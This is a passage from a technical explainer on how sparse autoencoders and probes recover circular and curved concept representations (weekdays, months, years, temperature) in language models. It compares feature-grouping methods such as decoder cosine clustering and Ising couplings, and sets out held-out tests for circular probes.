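Bhalla and colleagues made six variants of each of eight types of shape, scaled all 48 shapes to the same typical size and placed each in its own random subspace of a 128-dimensional space. Every artificial activation was the sum of four points, one from each of four randomly chosen shapes. They then trained nine TopK SAEs, each with 512 features. A TopK SAE keeps the K strongest features on each input and sets the rest to zero, and K ranged from 3 to 25.

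The embedding dimensions of the 48 shapes add up to 126, so the shapes could fit into 128 dimensions without superposition. Their subspaces still overlap because they are random, but language models probably pack concepts more tightly.

The main measure, restricted R², tests the definition of capture directly. For one shape and a chosen number of features n, it works as follows:

1. Run the SAE on the test activations and keep those that include the shape. The shape's true contribution to each is known.
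2. Find the decoder direction that explains the most variance in those contributions, subtract what it explains, and repeat until there are n directions.
3. Set every other feature's strength to zero, leaving the n chosen features at the strengths the SAE gave them.
4. Rebuild the shape's contribution from those n features and compare it with the true one. A perfect match scores 1, and always guessing the average contribution scores 0.

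A score near 1 when n equals the embedding dimension indicates that the SAE has captured the shape. The circle with eight features scores only 0.32 at n = 2 and doesn't reach 1 until n = 8. A circle with three evenly spaced features scores 0.46 at n = 2 and 1 at n = 3. This circle is about as compact as an SAE without negative strengths can make it, so a low score at the embedding dimension doesn't always mean that the shape is badly fragmented. Bhalla and colleagues also report scores for n up to two above the embedding dimension, which allows for the extra feature that such an SAE needs.

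Averaged over the shapes, restricted R² was highest near K = 4, the number of shapes in each activation, and fell at smaller and larger K. With a smaller K, features served several shapes at once, and each shape was shattered across unrelated groups. With a larger K, the SAE moved into dilution, with many redundant features active at every point. The evidence for the drop below K = 4 is weak, since only one of the nine SAEs had a K that small.

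The peak at K = 4 isn't evidence of capture in the strict sense either. The shapes' embedding dimensions average 2.6, so an SAE that fully captured four shapes at once would usually need about ten active features, and K = 4 allows only one per shape. The features' joint firing patterns (see the next section) separated the shapes most cleanly at a K of about 8 to 16, which is much closer to ten.

In a follow-up study, *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) put 128 shapes into 128 dimensions, half of them line segments and half curved. Together the shapes need nearly twice as many dimensions as the space has, so the experiment tests superposition. They compared a TopK SAE with block-sparse featurizers, which use small blocks of directions as their basic units instead of single directions. A block-sparse featurizer selects a few whole blocks for each input and lets the coordinates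 inside them take any value. Three versions recovered the shapes with an average R² between 0.93 and 0.97, while knowing the true subspaces would give 0.99. The SAE reached about 0.53, even with its best settings and as many features per shape as the shape's embedding dimension. It was allowed negative strengths, so a restriction to positive ones can't explain the low score.

In *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (2026), Jerpelea and Ananthram found a smaller gap on similar shapes, with single SAE features averaging 0.36 and blocks 0.77. Grouping the SAE's features after training, according to when they fired, raised its score to between 0.60 and 0.65. When some concepts tended to appear together, the same grouping methods reached only 0.41 to 0.59, because features from different shapes also fired together. The SAE therefore often contains the information about a shape, but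 the researcher has to find the right group of features to recover it.

### Why extra features lower the loss

An SAE could encode a circle with three or four features, but the sparsity penalty leads training to produce more. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained SAEs on points from a single circle of radius 1, with a penalty on total feature strength. The loss kept falling slightly as they added features, and levelled off only after dozens. In the solutions with 4, 8 and 24 features, each feature covered its own arc.

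A short calculation shows where the saving comes from. Suppose N features are evenly spaced round the circle, and the SAE rebuilds each point exactly from the nearest two. The total strength is 1 at a feature's own angle and higher in between, because two directions that point apart partly cancel. The average is tan(π/N) / (π/N). The last column of this table gives the error if the SAE uses only the nearest feature:

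| Features on the circle | Average total strength for exact reconstruction | Average squared error with one active feature |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.65 | 29% |
| 4 | 1.27 | 18% |
| 8 | 1.05 | 5% |
| 24 | 1.01 | 0.6% |

Total strength can't fall below 1, the length of the vector itself, so the first few extra features reduce it a lot and later ones very little. The last column matters for SAEs that limit the number of active features, such as TopK SAEs. With 24 features, using one active feature is almost as good as using two, and it leaves more active features for other concepts. Fel and colleagues argue more generally that representing a curved shape faithfully takes several active features at once, while approximating a small region of it takes only one, so a tight limit favours many local features.

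### The cost to rarer concepts

Features that tile a common circle aren't available for anything else. Michaud and colleagues treat SAE training as the problem of allocating N features among concepts. If concept i occurs with frequency pᵢ and has loss Lᵢ(nᵢ) when it gets nᵢ features, the best allocation minimises the sum of pᵢLᵢ(nᵢ). This assumes that each feature serves only one concept and that different concepts occupy perpendicular subspaces, which Michaud and colleagues acknowledge isn't true of real networks.

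Suppose a circle appears on one token in ten and the penalty is 0.1 per unit of strength. Going from 8 features to 24 lowers the loss by about 0.005 each time the circle appears, or 0.0005 per token, which is about 0.00003 for each of the 16 added features. Giving a feature to an ordinary concept that had none lowers the loss by 0.9 each time the concept appears. The 16 features therefore reduce the loss more when used for the circle than for ordinary concepts that each appear less than about once in 29,000 tokens.

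Whether common concepts take up most of a large dictionary depends on two rates. Michaud and colleagues assume that the frequency of the i-th most common concept falls as i^−(1+α), and that the loss on a concept with n features falls as n^−β. If β is larger than α, the number of concepts with at least one feature grows in proportion to the dictionary size N. If β is smaller, it grows only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)). With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, a dictionary ten times larger covers only about five times as many concepts. A single manifold can be enough to fill most of the dictionary. In one simulation, the most common concept was a manifold whose loss fell slowly, and all the others were ordinary on-or-off features. An SAE with 100 million features found only 3 million concepts, because nearly all the other features went to the manifold.

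The strongest evidence against this happening in practice comes from the same paper. The slow improvement appeared on circles and spheres of fixed radius. When Michaud and colleagues let the radius vary between 0.5 and 2, as it might if radius measures a concept's intensity, the loss stopped improving at about two features per embedding dimension, one for each end of each axis, or about four for a circle.

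The encoder is a likely reason. It switches a feature on when the activation extends far enough in a certain direction. Limiting a feature to 15° either side of its angle on a circle of radius 1 requires a threshold of 0.97. With that threshold, the feature would be active up to 61° either side at radius 2 and never active at radius 0.5. An encoder of this kind can't limit a feature to the same narrow range of angles at every radius.

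Michaud and colleagues also looked for signs of dense tiling in Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma models. Neighbours among 24 features spaced evenly around a circle have a cosine similarity of 0.97, so dense tiling should produce many pairs at least this close. Some SAEs had between 10 and 100 features with a neighbour above 0.97, out of many thousands. In the SAE they examined more closely, those neighbours were never active, so the pairs weren't dividing up a shape. They don't think this evidence is conclusive, because they don't know the true shapes or frequencies of concepts in language models, and a curve that ripples through many dimensions might behave differently from a circle.

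### What the size of a group reveals

The number of features in a group depends on the SAE's size, its sparsity setting, how common the concept is and how much its intensity varies. It doesn't give the concept's dimension, because groups of 3, 4, 8 or 24 features can each reconstruct the same circle.

How well an SAE reconstructs a manifold also depends on the manifold's shape. In *The Geometric Wall*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs with up to 4,096 features on 150 synthetic manifolds whose intrinsic dimension and curvature varied independently. Among manifolds with at least seven intrinsic dimensions, intrinsic dimension was the main predictor of how quickly extra features reduced reconstruction error. Curvature was the main predictor of the error that remained in the largest SAEs, which reconstructed flat manifolds almost perfectly. A large group of features may therefore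 mean that the manifold is strongly curved, that it has many intrinsic dimensions, or that the SAE had more features than it needed.

The same concept can have very different numbers of intrinsic coordinates, response dimensions and SAE features. InceptionV1, an image classifier, has a well-known family of neurons that respond to curves at particular orientations. SAE features for these curves divide up the orientations in the same way, only more finely. Fel and colleagues showed the network artificial curves at every orientation and found that one block of a block-sparse featurizer stayed active throughout. Its response traced a loop that went round once in one plane, twice in a second and three times in a third, and these three planes accounted for 89% of the variance. Curve orientation has one intrinsic coordinate, but the response needs about six dimensions, and the number of SAE features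 depends on how finely the SAE divides the orientations.

To estimate a group's dimension, a researcher should rebuild the activations from the whole group and apply PCA to the result. Applying PCA to the feature strengths would give a different answer. For the circle with eight features, the rebuilt points lie in a plane, but the eight strengths vary in more than two dimensions.

Comparing two SAEs feature by feature can mislead in a similar way, because two equally good dictionaries can divide the same circle at different points. A feature's nearest match in the other dictionary can have a cosine as low as 0.71 with four features, 0.92 with eight, and 0.99 with 24. A researcher who required a cosine of 0.95 could conclude that the coarser dictionaries were unstable and the finest one was reliable, although all of them describe the circle equally consistently. Comparing the planes that the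 groups span, or the shapes they rebuild, makes more sense. Bhalla and colleagues found that, for SAEs trained on Llama, individual features matched poorly between dictionaries while the geometry they encoded together matched well.

Block-sparse featurizers reduce this problem but don't remove it. When Jerpelea and Ananthram trained one with ten different random seeds, some shapes were split between two blocks, and the shapes that were split varied from run to run. Every shape fitted into a single block in at least one run, so the splits resulted from training rather than from the shapes themselves.

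## Which features fire together, and what that shows

A sparse autoencoder for a language model may have 65,000 features, with no labels showing which eight or twenty of them together form a circle. So researchers have to propose a group before they can test it. They can look for features that point in similar directions, or for features that are active on the same inputs.

### Grouping features by direction

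Engels and colleagues used directions. Because the sparsity penalty tends to give a circle many features, each pointing almost the same way as its neighbours, a search for features with similar directions should turn up circles. The search has three steps:

1. Measure the cosine similarity between decoder directions and sort the features into clusters.
2. Run many activations through the SAE and rebuild each one from a single cluster, with every other feature set to zero. Skip inputs on which no feature in the cluster is active.
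3. Apply PCA to the rebuilt activations and look for a shape.

Engels and colleagues first tried the method on synthetic data with two circles in perpendicular planes, with only one circle present at a time. The method recovered both circles almost exactly, but this was an easy case because the circles never overlapped or appeared together.

For GPT-2 small, they divided about 25,000 features from layer 7 into 1,000 clusters and inspected roughly 500 of the clusters by eye. Three stood out, showing the days of the week, the months, and the years of the twentieth century, each in order around a circle. The Mistral 7B dictionary, with 65,536 features, was too large for the same clustering algorithm, so they linked each feature to its two nearest neighbours, deleted links with a cosine similarity below 0.5, and treated each connected set as a cluster. They inspected about 2,000 of the roughly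 2,700 clusters and found the days and months again, but no other obvious examples.

Inspecting about 2,500 clusters turned up only five circles, and Engels and colleagues don't know why. Most multi-dimensional features may need more than two dimensions, the clustering may be too weak, some clusters may represent concepts nobody recognised, or there may be few to find.

The threshold of 0.5 also limits which circles the Mistral search can find. If N features are evenly spaced around a circle centred on zero, neighbours have a cosine of cos(360°/N):

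| Features on the circle | Cosine between neighbours | Link survives a threshold of 0.5? |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −0.50 | no |
| 4 | 0.00 | no |
| 5 | 0.31 | no |
| 6 | 0.50 | borderline |
| 8 | 0.71 | yes |

With eight features, the method puts even opposite ones in the same cluster, because a chain of neighbours connects them. It misses the circle when there are only three or four features, although these are the most compact ways an SAE can represent it. A direction shared by the whole group would raise the cosines, but not always enough for the method to cluster the features. For example, three features spaced evenly around a cone whose sides slope at 45° have pairwise cosines of only 0.25.

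### Two measures of whether a shape splits

Engels and colleagues don't count a two-dimensional cloud of points as a truly multi-dimensional feature if it splits into two independent quantities or into two detectors that are never active together. They devised a separate measure for each case.

The separability index tests whether a cloud of points combines two independent quantities. It uses mutual information, which measures in bits how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. The researchers rotate the axes through 1,000 angles, estimate the mutual information between the two coordinates at each angle, and keep the lowest value. If that value is near zero, some choice of axes splits the cloud into two unrelated quantities, as latitude and longitude might be.

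For the ideal weekday heptagon, the index is 1.95 bits. The minimum occurs when one axis runs along a day's direction, as in the cosine and sine coordinates used earlier. The sine identifies the day, so it determines the cosine. But four evenly spaced values, such as the seasons, would score zero. Turning the axes by 45° makes them parallel to the sides of the square formed by the four points, so knowing one coordinate doesn't help predict the other. A low score therefore doesn't rule out a cyclic concept, particularly one with few values.

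The mixture index checks for detectors that are never active together. It is the largest share of the active points that lie close to any one straight line, meaning within a tenth of the points' typical distance from that line. Two such detectors produce points along two separate rays, so at least half the points lie on one line. The ideal heptagon has an index of 2/7, or 29%, because no line passes close to more than two of its seven corners.

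A shape that is hard to split in either way has a high separability index and a low mixture index. Engels and colleagues averaged each index over several pairs of principal components, then ranked all 1,000 GPT-2 clusters by separability index × (1 − mixture index). The cluster for days ranked 9th, the one for years 15th and the one for months 28th.

The measures shorten the search considerably, but a high score doesn't show that a cluster forms a circle, since many clusters with no obvious cyclic meaning scored as well or better. The ranking also depends on how the researchers combine the two measures. When they instead ranked each cluster by the better of its positions on two separate lists, the days and years came 8th and 12th, but the months fell to 105th.

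### A model of which features are on

Bhalla and colleagues group features by when they are active. Simply counting how often features are active together can mislead, because a feature that is active on nearly every token will be active alongside every other feature, and two features may be active together only because both respond to the same topic. Bhalla and colleagues address both problems with an Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets and neuroscientists later used for groups of neurons.

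The model ignores feature strengths and records only whether each feature is on (s = +1) or off (s = −1). It gives each pattern of on and off states the probability

p(s) ∝ exp( Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ hᵢsᵢ )

where the first sum runs over all pairs of features and the second over single features. The number hᵢ is feature i's field, and Jᵢⱼ is the coupling between features i and j. The formula becomes easier to interpret when every feature except i has a known state. The odds that feature i is on are then

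exp( 2hᵢ + 2 Σ Jᵢⱼsⱼ )

where the sum runs over the other features. Switching feature j from off to on multiplies these odds by exp(4Jᵢⱼ). A coupling of 0.5 makes the odds about seven times higher, a coupling of −0.5 makes them about seven times lower, and a coupling of zero leaves them unchanged.

The field accounts for how often a feature is active overall. A feature that is almost always active gets a large field and needs only weak couplings, because its activity rate already explains its overlap with the others. Each coupling describes the dependence that remains between two features given the states of all the others.

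Suppose an SAE has a general feature for cooking, active on 10% of tokens, and two narrower features, one for ingredients and one for kitchen tools. Each narrow feature is active on 20% of the cooking tokens and 1% of the rest, and the two are independent within each set of tokens. The narrow features are active together about five times as often as expected by chance. But the Ising coupling between them is exactly zero, because the cooking feature explains all of the excess overlap. Each narrow feature has a coupling of 0.80 with the cooking feature.

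This correction works only if the dictionary contains a feature for the shared cause. Removing the cooking feature from the example gives the two narrow features a coupling of 0.46, even though their relationship hasn't changed. "Direct dependence" in an Ising model means dependence that the other features in the model don't explain, so a topic that the SAE doesn't represent can still make unrelated features look like a group.

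Fitting the model exactly requires summing probabilities over every possible pattern of states, which is impossible for thousands of features. In their synthetic experiments, Bhalla and colleagues instead chose the couplings that best predict each feature's state from the states of all the others, with a penalty that keeps the couplings small. They then grouped the features with a standard algorithm for finding communities in a network, using the size of each coupling and ignoring its sign. They also checked whether a few principal components accounted for most of the variation in each group's feature strengths. This check could reject some real circles, because the strengths of many local features vary in more dimensions than the points those features rebuild.

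### What the sign of a coupling means

Bhalla and colleagues ignore the sign of the couplings when forming groups because the features for one manifold may be active together or exclude one another. Under capture, the same few features are active everywhere on the shape, so their couplings are mostly positive. When features tile the shape with little overlap, the others are usually off when one is on, so the couplings are mostly negative. Under dilution, features that cover the same region have positive couplings, and features that cover different regions have negative ones.

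To summarise the pattern, they average the signs of all the couplings in a group, which gives a number between −1 and +1. A small group with an average near +1 indicates capture, a large group with an average near −1 indicates tiling by single features, and a large group with an average near zero indicates dilution. The boundaries depend on a threshold that the definition does not specify. Suppose each feature in the circle with eight features has a positive coupling with its two neighbours and a negative one with the other five. Of the 28 pairs, 8 are positive and 20 are negative, so the average is −0.43. This counts as tiling by single features if the threshold is 0.4, but as dilution if it is 0.5.

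Negative couplings are weaker evidence of a manifold than positive ones. Features for different dog breeds may exclude one another without lying on any curve. TopK SAEs also cause some exclusion, because they fix the number of active features, so one feature can displace another. A researcher can't distinguish a ring of weekdays from a list of unrelated alternatives by couplings alone, and still has to reconstruct the activations and examine their shape.

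Exclusion is also hard to measure for rare features. If two unrelated features are each active on one token in a thousand, they will both be active on about one token in a million by chance. Finding no joint activations in a million tokens is therefore very weak evidence that the features exclude each other. In ten million tokens, we would expect about ten by chance, so finding none would be strong evidence of exclusion.

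### Recovering known shapes

On the synthetic benchmark of 48 shapes, the Ising couplings formed clear blocks that matched the true shapes when the SAE used about 8 to 16 active features per input. The blocks were faint with fewer active features, and with many more, the features for a single shape split into several blocks. Rebuilding activations from the recovered groups reproduced all eight types of shape, from circles to Möbius strips, even though the algorithm had no information about which features belonged together.

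This benchmark leaves out the hardest problem, concepts that tend to appear together, because it chooses the shapes in each activation at random. Such concepts occur in real text, and how much they reduce accuracy depends on the grouping method. Jerpelea and Ananthram tried two methods. When concepts began to appear together, average R² fell by 0.19 with one method but only 0.06 with the other, which uses partial correlation. Like an Ising coupling, partial correlation measures the link between two features after accounting for the rest. The smaller loss therefore supports the reasoning behind the Ising model, though neither method is an Ising model.

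However, they report little success recovering manifolds from SAEs for real vision models. They tried correlations and Ising-style couplings, among other methods, before turning to block-sparse featurizers.

### Shapes in Llama 3.1 8B

Bhalla and colleagues then looked at layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B. They trained five types of SAE on 500 million tokens and collected activations for concepts whose values they knew, such as temperature, age, colour, weekday and year. For temperature, they varied the number in prompts such as "Today it's 70 degrees Fahrenheit outside".

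On average, none of these SAEs represented the concepts compactly. The share of a concept's variance that the SAE could reconstruct rose as the researchers allowed more features, and levelled off only when the number of features was well above the concept's embedding dimension, as expected under dilution.

Tuning curves, an idea from neuroscience, plot each feature's strength against the value of the concept, which shows how the features represent the concept together. Bhalla and colleagues plotted these curves for each SAE's ten leading features for the concept of years. Many features responded smoothly over a limited range of years, and their ranges overlapped. In most of the SAEs, some features tracked the last digit and were active once every ten years, while others carried information about the decade.

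A feature active for 1907, 1917 and 1927 covers separate points on the curve, rather than one stretch as a tile would, and only a decade feature can distinguish those points. This arrangement fits a helix, the shape that Bhalla and colleagues assign to years, in which each turn could correspond to a decade. But it complicates grouping. In an idealised dictionary with ten digit features and twenty decade features, no two digit features would be active together, and neither would any two decade features, but each digit feature would be active with every decade feature for some year. An algorithm might return one group of thirty features or two separate groups.

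The separability index could also split such a shape. If all the years appear equally often, knowing the decade doesn't help predict the last digit, so the two are independent in the same way as latitude and longitude. Whether "year" is then one manifold or two independent features is partly a matter of definition. Firing patterns can show that there are two parts, but not whether the model uses them as one quantity.

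### Directions against joint activity

To compare ways of grouping features, Bhalla and colleagues took the three leading features for each of three concepts (colours, days and temperature) and measured how similar each pair of features was in five ways:

| Measure | What it compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Decoder cosine | the features' directions | failed to separate the concepts |
| Pearson correlation | the features' strengths across inputs | failed to separate the concepts |
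| Pointwise mutual information | joint activity relative to chance | less clean than the two below |
| Conditional co-activation | how often one feature is active when another is | among the cleanest |
| Ising coupling | dependence after allowing for all other features | among the cleanest |

They conclude that belonging to a manifold depends on when features are active, not on their directions. This conclusion directly challenges the method of Engels and colleagues, and part of it is clearly right. Features that span a shape compactly can be perpendicular, and so can features that cover different regions of it. For example, *Disentangling Latent Embeddings with Sparse Linear Concept Cones (SLiCC)* (2025) reports that, for images, the average cosine between directions for the same concept was −0.056, slightly lower than the average between concepts, although joint activity clearly showed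 the groups. The training method had imposed those groups, however, so the example shows only that cosines can miss a real group.

The comparison uses only nine features, which make 36 pairs, and only 9 of those pairs belong to the same concept. The researchers judged success by whether those 9 pairs stood out in a plot. The choice of features may also have put cosine similarity at a disadvantage. Elsewhere in the paper, Bhalla and colleagues select leading features one at a time and subtract what each explains before choosing the next. If they did the same here, they would rarely have picked pairs of features with similar directions, which cosine clustering finds most easily. Conditional co-activation is also much simpler to calculate than Ising couplings and separated the concepts about as well, so the test gives no reason to prefer Ising couplings.

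Decoder directions do carry some information about which features are active in the same stretch of text. In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024) recorded which features of a Gemma-2-2B SAE were active within the same 256-token block, across 50,000 documents. They grouped the features once by these records alone and once by the cosine similarity of their decoder directions. The two groupings agreed far more than expected by chance, by 954 standard deviations on one measure.

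The groups that Li and colleagues found were broad, however. When they divided the features into two groups, one covered code and mathematics and the other covered English text. With three groups, the English group split roughly into dialogue and scientific papers. These are topics, and nothing suggests that the features within a topic trace a curve. Features for Monday and Thursday may both be active somewhere in a 256-token passage about a work schedule, but they will rarely be active on the same token. Counting which features fire in the same long window therefore mostly groups them by subject, and it takes counts on single tokens to show which features might divide up one concept.

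Grouping features by direction gives different results from grouping them by joint activity. Clustering by the cosine similarity of their directions works best when many features lie close together along a shape, which may be why it found weekday circles in two models. Joint activity can also find compact or widely spaced groups, but it is more likely to group unrelated concepts that appear in the same contexts. Engels and colleagues suggested combining the two by linking features that are similar on either measure.

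### Groups that nobody was looking for

A search without labels is most valuable when it finds a concept that researchers hadn't thought to test. Bhalla and colleagues applied the Ising method to an SAE with 32,768 features, 64 of them active on a typical token. The method recovered groups for temperature, colours and political bias, whose shapes matched those they had already found with labelled data. It also found a group related to uncertainty in scientific writing, whose activations seemed to vary with the degree of measurement error and imprecision.

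The uncertainty group is a promising lead, but it is weaker evidence than the weekday circle. Weekdays have a known order that anyone can compare with the plot. For the uncertainty group, the researchers found the shape first and then worked out its meaning from the texts, so the interpretation needs a test on new sentences whose uncertainty has been rated independently. The published groups are selected examples, so they don't show how often the method returns something meaningful.

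Features that look unrelated or redundant on their own can make sense as part of a group. Goodfire, the interpretability company that led the work, summarizes it in *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, which describes two features from the temperature group. One, labeled "Cold weather and its effects", is active at one end of the curve, and the other, for extreme heat, is active at the opposite end. Both labels are accurate, but a reader couldn't tell from either one that the two features belong to a common scale.

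There is also evidence that groups of features can be more reproducible than their members. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2 with different random seeds. They counted a feature as reappearing in another SAE if that SAE had a feature whose cosine similarity to it was at least 0.7. Some features reappeared in almost none of the other SAEs, but the subspace these unstable features spanned was similar across SAEs. In a synthetic test, SAEs recovered the right subspace but divided it into different features each time, which shows how this can happen.

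This supports studying the features as a group, but it doesn't show that the unstable features form circles or curves. Their effective dimension was about 60% of the activation space's, or more than 450 dimensions in GPT-2, which is far more than any one concept's manifold has. Many of the features also responded to fragments of words, capital letters or punctuation.

### Mixed features and the question of use

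Some features belong to more than one group. A feature might be active for both warm temperatures and warm colours, which would link two separate manifolds. Others respond to several distant regions of the same manifold. Bhalla and colleagues call this mixed selectivity and consider it the main reason that grouping features after training is unreliable. An on-or-off model makes the problem harder because it treats a feature's weak response to one concept the same as its strong response to another.

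They describe the method as a workaround until better tools exist, and Goodfire says it is developing architectures designed to find manifolds directly. Learning the groups during training doesn't fully solve the problem. When Jerpelea and Ananthram trained block-sparse featurizers on two vision models, most concepts were still split between several blocks.

A clean group with an obvious shape doesn't show that positions between the known values mean anything, a point *Spokes, not a Ring* makes about fitted manifolds in general. It also doesn't show that the model uses the shape, as GPT-2's poor weekday arithmetic illustrates. The SAE and the statistics describe activations at one layer, so they would be the same even if no later layer used the shape.

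Engels and colleagues considered defining a representation by how the model uses it. A subspace would count only if replacing its contents with those from another prompt always made the model give the other prompt's answer. They kept their statistical definition because the alternative requires a particular task and set of prompts, so it can't guide a search for concepts nobody has thought of yet.

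## Fitting a coordinate and testing it on unseen data

A plot that shows the weekdays in a ring doesn't provide a rule for placing a new activation on that ring. Researchers can fit such a rule to some activations and test it on others. The meaning of a success depends on how the two sets differ. For example, a rule can identify the weekday correctly in thousands of new sentences even if the model represents the days as seven unrelated categories.

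### The circular probe

Engels and colleagues read positions with a circular probe, which they fit in three steps:

1. Record the activation at the weekday token in the 49 "Two days from Monday is" problems, which combine seven days with seven durations.
2. Use PCA to reduce each activation to its top five components.
3. Find the linear map that turns those five numbers into two outputs as close as possible to cos θ and sin θ, where θ is the day's angle on the circle. The best map has the smallest total squared error.

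A researcher reads a new activation by applying the same map and taking the angle of the resulting point. If the map outputs −0.7 and 0.5, the angle is about 144°, and the nearest day is Thursday, at 154°. The procedure is the same for months, with twelve angles and 144 prompts.

The PCA step limits overfitting. A linear map that uses all the entries in an activation vector, of which there are thousands, can usually send 49 activations to any 49 points. Reducing the input to five numbers prevents that, but the probe is still so flexible that a good fit doesn't show that the days are in calendar order.

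### Why seven days fit in almost any order

Two points span a line, three usually span a plane, and seven mean activations with no special alignment span six dimensions. A linear map with six inputs and a constant has seven adjustable numbers for each output, so it can match any seven target values exactly. It can therefore fit the seven means perfectly to the corners of a heptagon, even in alphabetical order.

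With five components, the map has six adjustable numbers for seven targets. That leaves one degree of freedom per output, or one way in which the fit can fail. Twelve months leave six. The table also gives the average R² for the mean activations if a researcher assigns the days or months to the circle in random order:

| Components kept | Days: degrees of freedom left | Days: average R² in random order | Months: degrees of freedom left | Months: average R² in random order |
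|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 0.33 | 9 | 0.18 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.83 | 6 | 0.45 |
| 6 | 0 | 1.00 | 5 | 0.55 |

For the days, an R² of 0.83 leaves a typical error of 0.41 on a circle of radius 1. Each correct point is 0.43 from the boundary with the next day, so a five-component probe would usually identify most of the days in its training data, even with the days in a meaningless order.

These figures apply to the means. A meaningless order is harder to fit to individual prompts if the days barely differ along some components. The map then needs large weights to pick up the small differences, and those weights also magnify the variation between prompts.

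### What different held-out data can show

Researchers can keep back three kinds of data, which support different claims:

| Held-out data | Example | What success supports |
|---|---|---|
| New prompts from the same template | "Five days from Monday is", after fitting on other durations | The days differ in a consistent way |
| New contexts | "Monday" in a news report | The same rule works outside the original prompts |
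| New concept values | Thursday, after fitting on the other six days | Positions follow the proposed shape |

New prompts are the easiest test to pass. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) describes a "probe" with no learned parameters, which looks up the label each word had in the training data. If that data includes all seven weekday names, the lookup is always right. It would be equally accurate if the days were labelled in alphabetical order, so accuracy on new prompts is no evidence that the features represent the days in weekday order or on a circle.

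New contexts are a harder test than new examples from the same context. In *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) trained some probes to read numbers in ordinary text and others to read them in artificial mathematical prompts. In Llama 3.2 1B, both sets of probes worked well on new examples of the kind of text they were trained on. The probes trained on ordinary text also worked on the artificial prompts, but not vice versa.

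Gupta and colleagues fitted the weekday plane to 16,879 short excerpts of web text ending in a weekday, then tested it by projecting another 32,799 onto it. Activations for the same day had a typical scatter of 0.65 ring radii, while neighbouring days were 0.90 radii apart. Much of this scatter arose because the preceding text shifted all seven days together. A sideways shift of 0.65 radii turns the angle by 33°, and the boundary with the next day is only 26° away, so a probe with a fixed centre can misclassify the day even when the ring is intact. Subtracting the shared shift reduced the scatter to 0.23 radii, but the researchers had to run each excerpt with all seven weekdays to estimate that shift.

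### Predicting a day the probe has never seen

Holding out a whole day tests the shape more directly. Suppose the model represents the days as seven unrelated categories, with mean activations all equally far apart, and a researcher fits a five-component probe on six of them. The seventh day's activation projects to the centre of the other six, so the probe returns the average of their six target points. Since the seven targets add up to zero, this average lies directly opposite the correct point, 0.17 from the centre. The probe would therefore get all seven days wrong when each was held out in turn, whereas it would get them all right if the means formed a regular heptagon.

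This test only works if the researcher also excludes the held-out day from the PCA. Choosing the layer or the number of components by the held-out score would make the result look better than it is.

Štefánik and colleagues ran this kind of test on six language models with a different probe. Their probe gives each possible label a score built from sine waves, whose frequency, phase and size are learned. A sine wave also has a value at labels missing from the training data, so the probe can predict a day that was left out of training. In every model, it identified 6 of the 7 days and 11 of the 12 months. An older, less constrained probe identified 3 to 7 days and 5 to 10 months.

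The misses were always Monday and January. When the researchers reversed the lists, the misses moved to Sunday and December, so the errors depended on being first in the list, not on the particular day or month. They suspect that the probe has trouble with the label zero. It always got the last position right, which suggests that it doesn't have a general problem with the ends of a list.

This is much better evidence of ordered structure than accuracy on new prompts. However, the score reported for each probe is its best held-out score, which may be optimistic. The sine waves also don't have to complete exactly one cycle a week, so the result supports an orderly, wave-like arrangement more directly than a closed circle.

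It isn't always obvious which values are new. In *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, Levy and Geva (2024) fitted a separate circular probe for each digit of a number. They trained the probes on 1,800 numbers up to 2,000 and tested them on the other 200. Averaged over all but the earliest layers, the probes got every digit right for 91% of the test numbers in Llama 3 8B and 92% in Mistral 7B.

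The test numbers were new, but each digit from 0 to 9 had appeared many times in training. When Levy and Geva wrote the numbers in other bases, accuracy was typically no higher than 20%. Placing all 2,000 values on a single circle succeeded less than 1% of the time. These results are good evidence that the models represent base-10 digits. They don't show that 3 lies between 2 and 4 on a circle, because a probe that had learned ten unrelated digit categories could also pass this test.

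### Holding out whole regions

When a concept has many values, researchers can hold out a whole range of them from a probe's training data. *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023) explains that a probe could draw a plausible world map even if the model represented only which country each place is in, because the probe could learn where the countries are from its training labels. The paper therefore tests probes on countries, states, centuries and decades missing from their training data. It also holds out whole types of entity to check whether the model represents the locations of cities and natural landmarks in the same coordinate system.

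For example, the original probe for Llama-2-7B predicted locations in New York City with an R² of 0.22 on ordinary held-out places. But *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) reports that the probes did only slightly better than chance on boroughs left out of the training data. It concludes that scores this low could come from either a map of the city or clues in the names, such as the name of a borough.

R² can be misleading for a single held-out region because it compares the errors with the spread of the true values. Suppose a probe for release years has a typical error of five years. Its R² would be 0.94 over dates spread evenly from 1950 to 2020, but −2 within a single decade, because always guessing the middle of the decade would be more accurate. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) avoids this problem by combining the predictions for all held-out groups before calculating R², and by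 reporting the typical error for each group in years or degrees.

The same paper divides the death years of historical figures into five periods. When a middle period is held out, the probe has training data on both sides and must interpolate. When the earliest or latest is held out, it must extrapolate, which is usually harder. A circle has no ends, so a held-out weekday always has neighbours on both sides.

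### Checking the order and the shape

The seven days of the week have 360 cyclic orders if rotations and reflections don't count as different. A natural control compares calendar order with the other 359.

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) uses a control task that gives each word a random label and keeps it the same in every sentence. *Understanding AI from the Inside* defines a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on such a control. For the weekday circle, the equivalent control would give every "Monday" the same wrong position. Shuffling the labels separately for each prompt would be a much weaker control, because any representation that distinguishes the days would score higher than it.

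For each of the 360 orders, one possible test would hold out each day in turn, refit the probe and measure the error in the held-out day's position. If all orders were equally likely to have the lowest error, calendar order would have it only 0.28% of the time. With six components, comparing training errors instead would be useless because all 360 orders would fit perfectly. Orders that advance by two or three days at a time might also have low held-out error if the loop bends into further dimensions, because those orders match cos 2θ and cos 3θ.

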